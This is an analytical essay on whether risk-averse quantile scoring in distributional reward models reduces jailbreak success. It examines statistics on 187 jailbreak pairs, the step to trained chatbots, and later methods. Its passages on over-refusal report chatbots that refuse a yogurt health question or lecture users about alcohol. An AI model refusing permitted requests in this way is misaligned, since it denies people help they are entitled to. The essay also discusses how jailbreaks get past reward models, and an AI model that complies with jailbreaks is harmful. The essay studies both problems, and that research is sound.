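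Risk-averse scoring may also be limited by mismatched generalisation. Some of the attacks collected by Wei and colleagues disguise the request, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model may not recognise a disguised answer as harmful. Nothing would then widen its score distribution for that answer. The low jailbreak rate of the harmlessness-only model suggests that few of the 187 pairs were of this kind, or that the model could rank them correctly just by recognising a refusal. Results for each type of attack would show whether the quantile helps mainly where objectives compete, as the theory predicts.

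### A quantile of ten scores

The categorical model's result, the best in the table, depends on a detail the paper leaves out. By the usual definition, the model's 0.01-quantile is the lowest of its ten scores at which the running total of probability reaches 1%, so it can take only ten values. Responses with 2% and 40% of their probability on the bottom score both have a quantile of 0, so they tie. The entropy bonus in training would make such ties more common.

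The jailbreak rate counts only pairs in which the jailbroken response scores strictly higher, so each tie would count as a success for the reward model. More ties could therefore lower the rate even if the model did not rank any additional refusals first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues do not say how they computed the quantile or treated ties, but ties probably don't explain the result unless the two measures treated them differently. Under the same strict rule, each tie on the helpfulness test would count as an error, so frequent ties should have lowered accuracy when the researchers switched to the quantile. Accuracy stayed at 66.2%. They may well have interpolated between the ten scores, which would separate the response with 2% on the bottom score from the one with 40%.

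### How much of the gain could be chance?

The paper reports no error bars, significance tests or repeated training runs, but the rates and the number of pairs are enough for a rough estimate of how much chance matters. The standard model's rate of 25.1% is about 12 points above the categorical model's 13.4%. If each reward model had scored its own independent sample of 187 pairs, that difference would have a standard error of 4 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The mean-and-variance model's 20.3% is only 5 points below the standard rate, with a standard error of 4.3, so chance could easily explain the difference. Chance could also easily explain the apparent harm from ranking DPL models by their means, where the gaps are 5 and 7 points and the standard errors are nearly 5.

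All the models scored the same 187 pairs, so a paired test would be more suitable. It uses only the pairs on which two models disagree and measures how unevenly those pairs split. The standard model preferred the jailbroken answer in nine more pairs than the risk-averse mean-and-variance model did. If the two models disagreed on only 17 pairs, split 13 to 4, that difference would be just significant at the usual 5% level. If they disagreed on 61, split 35 to 26, it would be weak evidence of a real difference. The published percentages are compatible with both cases.

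The overlap hardly matters for the categorical model. In the least favourable case, the standard and risk-averse models never prefer the jailbroken answer in the same pair. The standard model then prefers it in 47 pairs where the risk-averse model does not, and the reverse happens in 25, a difference of 2.6 standard errors. Switching from the mean to the quantile within the categorical model has a clearer effect, of at least 3.8 standard errors. The same switch within the mean-and-variance model has an effect of at least 1.9 standard errors, so the quantile probably helped there too, although that model's advantage over standard training is doubtful.

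All these figures are calculated as if the pairs were independent, but they may not be. Wei and colleagues tried their full range of attacks on a curated set of 32 harmful requests, and used only the best attacks on a further 317. If the 187 pairs came entirely from the curated set, each request would appear about six times on average. A reward model that misjudges one version of a request is likely to misjudge others, so the pairs would carry less information than 187 independent pairs. If they carried only as much information as half that many independent pairs, the categorical model's advantage over the standard model would shrink from 2.9 standard errors to about 2.1, with the two sets of scores treated as separate samples.

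A test on the pairs cannot show how much the rates would vary if the researchers trained the models again. Fine-tuning starts from partly random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs with identical settings can rank close pairs differently. Several runs of each model would show whether the categorical model's advantage persists and whether the mean-and-variance model has one. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method with the standard and DPL models, but it lists exactly the same rates for them as Siththaranjan and co-authors do, so its table is not a second measurement.

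## Would the result hold for a trained chatbot, and what have later methods shown?

The jailbreak rates describe how reward models rank finished responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that if a reward model scores a jailbroken response above the safe one, a chatbot trained with it through RLHF will give the jailbroken response. Their claim to reduce jailbreaks needs the converse, that a chatbot will refuse if its reward model scores the refusal higher. This is harder to satisfy, because a refusal can score above one harmful answer and below another, and the chatbot could write either.

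### From a ranking to a chatbot

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model the chatbot started as. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the standard solution. The probability that the fully trained chatbot gives response y to prompt x is proportional to

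π(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π is the starting model's probability and r is the reward.

Suppose a jailbreak prompt makes the starting model comply 99 times for every refusal, and the reward model scores the refusal half a point higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of refusing by about 148, and the chatbot refuses 60% of the time. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds by only 2.7, and the chatbot still complies 97% of the time. Both cases count as the same success in the jailbreak rate, because it doesn't depend on how much higher the refusal scores or how often the starting model complies.

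The formula also describes an ideal that training can reach, at best, only for the kinds of prompt it includes. A chatbot trained on ordinary conversations may never be rewarded for refusing a jailbreak, even if the reward model would have ranked the refusal highly. Mismatched generalisation, the second cause of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed, could then persist even with a perfect reward model.

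Training also searches through many possible answers, so it finds mistakes that a fixed test set misses. The best risk-averse model preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of pairs. If a chatbot produced ten harmful answers to one prompt, and each had an independent 13.4% chance of outscoring the refusal, at least one would do so 76% of the time. Real answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still exceed the rate for a single answer.

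The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence on this problem, from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a stronger reward model, both when they trained the language model and when they picked the highest-scoring of several responses. RLHF would select for answers that score well with its reward model, but nobody had chosen the jailbroken answers in the 187 pairs for scoring well with the reward models being tested.

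### What a low quantile would reward

Cautious scoring could make the search for high-reward responses safer. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a simple case in which two responses have almost the same estimated reward but one estimate is much less certain. Ordinary RLHF favours the response with the slightly higher estimate, while scoring by a low quantile would favour the one with the more certain estimate.

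In DPL, though, the standard deviation is also an output of the network, so training could exploit errors in it too. A chatbot could earn reward by writing text that the network wrongly rates as uncontroversial, or bland text that really is uncontroversial.

Suppose someone asks how much alcohol is safe to drink in a day. A useful answer might have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.2, because some judges dislike the subject, while a polite refusal might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The quantile is about −0.8 for the answer and −0.7 for the refusal, so the refusal scores higher even though its mean is two points lower. This error would hardly lower helpfulness accuracy. A test of over-refusal would need harmless requests that look harmful, each paired with a good answer and a refusal.

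Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found over-refusal in chatbots trained on HH-RLHF rewards. They used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and varied the weight on each. When harmlessness was weighted most heavily, the chatbots refused even a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training scored such refusals highly, but another harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised them. The harmlessness-only model in the 2023 experiments may have had the same flaw, which would have improved its result on the jailbreak test.

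Lee and colleagues also had their two reward models rank responses from a chatbot not yet optimised for either objective. The two rankings agreed on only 26% of pairs, whereas unrelated scores would agree on half. The original HH-RLHF labels seldom contradict one another, but reward models trained on each part disagree strongly when they score the same responses. Some of this disagreement presumably arises because the harmlessness model favours needless refusals, so a wide spread of scores in a combined model could partly reflect bad harmlessness scores.

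### Many reward functions instead of one distribution

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reused the jailbreak test for their own method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL). POPL keeps a set of complete reward functions instead of giving each response a distribution. Each function is a variant of the last layer of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reward model. To select one, POPL shuffles the training comparisons and goes through them in order. At each comparison, it drops the candidates that get it wrong, unless all the remaining candidates do. Different shuffles put different comparisons first, so a candidate that favours helpfulness and one that favours harmlessness can both be selected. POPL then adds random noise to the selected functions and repeats the process.

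Each candidate scores both responses in a comparison, which avoids DPL's assumption that the two scores vary independently. The researchers ranked responses by the mean of the candidates' scores or, for caution, by the 10th percentile. They did the same with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, an older method that samples reward functions according to how well they fit the comparisons. The pair counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

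| Method | Ranked by | Jailbreak rate | Pairs out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPL | Mean | 17.6% | 33 | 66.1% |
| POPL | 10th percentile | 15.0% | 28 | 65.7% |
| Bayesian | Mean | 28.3% | 53 | 67.5% |
| Bayesian | 10th percentile | 27.8% | 52 | 50.4% |

Without risk-averse scoring, POPL reduced the count from the standard model's 47 pairs to 33, while neither DPL variant improved on the standard model. The 14-pair drop is about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as separate samples, so it could be due to chance. Scoring by the 10th percentile lowered POPL's count to 28, which is three more than risk-averse categorical DPL, a negligible difference.

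Risk-averse scoring barely changed the Bayesian method's jailbreak rate and reduced its helpfulness accuracy to chance. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that all the comparisons come from one reward function plus noise. Under that assumption, the sampled functions differ where the data leave the one function uncertain, which need not be where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. On the coin-toss problem from the 2023 paper, the method recovered the preferences of only one of the two groups. The failure suggests that scoring by a low percentile helps only when the spread of scores reflects the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, although poor samples could also explain why this one baseline failed.

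In their language-model experiments, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues only ranked existing responses, as in the 2023 experiments. They trained policies, the systems that reinforcement learning trains, in a simulated grid world and on simulated robots.

### Another way to subtract the spread

Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious score meant for use in RLHF itself. They imagine an adversary who may replace a response's reward distribution with a worse one but pays a cost for departing from the original. The worst result the adversary can achieve is

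−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the distribution. As β grows, the score approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution, the average inside the logarithm is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the score simplifies to

μ − σ²/(2β).

The 0.01-quantile is μ − 2.33σ, so its penalty grows in proportion to the standard deviation, while the new score's penalty grows with the square. The new penalty is the larger one only when σ is above 4.66β. If a jailbroken answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and a refusal has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, the quantile ranks the refusal higher. The new score does so only if β is below 3.75.

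The ranking under the new score also depends on the scale of DPL's scores. Doubling every score in a DPL model leaves the quantile ranking unchanged but quadruples the variances, which can change the order under the new score unless β doubles as well. Comparisons don't determine that scale, so developers would have to set β for each model.

The normal approximation also exaggerates the penalty for a divisive response. If half the judges value a response at 10 and half at 0, the exact score with β at 1 is about 0.7, close to the lower value. The normal formula gives −7.5, lower than any judge's value. Hahami and colleagues warn of this error when β is small.

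They want the variance to measure uncertainty about the reward model itself, and they suggest estimating it with several reward models or a Bayesian version of the last layer. DPL is designed to exclude that kind of uncertainty. The Bayesian baseline on the jailbreak test was a similar last-layer method, and its spread didn't help. A better formula for subtracting the spread won't help much with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness if the spread measures something else. Their paper is theoretical and includes neither a trained chatbot nor a jailbreak test.

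### Chatbots trained on cautious scores

In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained two chatbots from Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF. The reward model learned from numerical ratings of 19 attributes, including helpfulness and safety, and estimated 19 quantiles for each, from 0.05 to 0.95. A second network set each attribute's weight for a given prompt. Dorka rewarded one chatbot by the mean of the resulting distribution and the other by the average of −exp(−λr), where r is the reward and λ sets the degree of caution. The second reward ranks responses in the same order as Hahami and colleagues' score with β equal to 1/λ.

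By the end of training, the cautious chatbot's responses had higher estimated rewards at the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25 and a similar mean. These estimates came from the same reward model used in training. They show that RLHF can raise the low end of a learned reward distribution without lowering the mean much, but they don't show that people would find the responses less harmful. Dorka did not test jailbreaks.

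Dorka calls the final distribution a mixture, but the formula averages the attributes' quantiles, which also makes the result harder to apply to helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, with equal weights. A mixture would put half the probability on each score, but averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every quantile, with no spread. The risk-averse scoring used to train the chatbot therefore accounted for uncertainty within each attribute but largely missed conflict between them.

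Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, came closer to DPL with a reward model that learns a normal distribution for each response from comparisons alone. They used it to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on HH-RLHF prompts, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses against GPT-4o's. With a standard reward model, the chatbot's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps and then fell. With a penalty for uncertainty, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. Raising the penalty to five times its usual weight stopped the chatbot from learning a stable strategy.

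The penalty that worked for Sun and colleagues was based on how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses. They chose overlap because a wide distribution far from the rest still leaves little doubt about the ranking. They also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation σ, which has the same form as DPL's quantile for a normal distribution, and got a lower win rate. This is the closest thing to a direct test of DPL's risk-averse rule in RLHF, although the result may depend on the multiple, and the reward model was trained on different data.

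Their two published examples also concern over-refusal. The chatbot trained on the standard reward model lectured users who asked how much alcohol they could drink per day or how to get free clothes, while the one trained with the uncertainty penalty answered both questions. If the standard reward model scores refusals too highly and those scores are uncertain, penalizing uncertainty can make a chatbot more likely to help. Two chosen examples can't show how often that happens, and the researchers did not test jailbreaks.

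### When developers know the labels

Developers who know which objective each label reflects can train a separate model for each objective instead of inferring the conflict from a spread of scores. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, explain that it trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on harmfulness comparisons. RLHF then maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a set limit.

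Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train a separate model for each objective and combine them, but reply that the objective behind a label often goes unrecorded. HH-RLHF does record it, so the researchers could have scored the 187 pairs with a combination of their two single-objective models. That would have shown how much of the benefit of knowing the objective is recovered by DPL, which doesn't use it.

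Developers who use separate models must still choose how to treat risk. A chatbot that gives 100 responses with a harm score of 1 has the same average score as one that gives 99 harmless responses and one with a score of 100. Chittepu and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of a chatbot's harm scores with that of the model it was trained from, and can put extra weight on the worst cases. Their distribution covers many prompts and responses, whereas DPL's covers different judgements of a single response. A response that every judge considers dangerous would have a narrow distribution in DPL but would count fully among the worst cases in Chittepu and colleagues' method.

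Chatbots trained this way gave more harmless responses than those trained with Safe RLHF, both on the test portion of BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and on HarmBench, a benchmark outside the training data. Their helpfulness remained competitive. Of the experiments with trained chatbots, this one gives the most direct evidence that attention to the worst cases reduces harmful output. But its cost model learns from comparisons labelled for harm, and DPL was meant for situations where developers don't have those labels.
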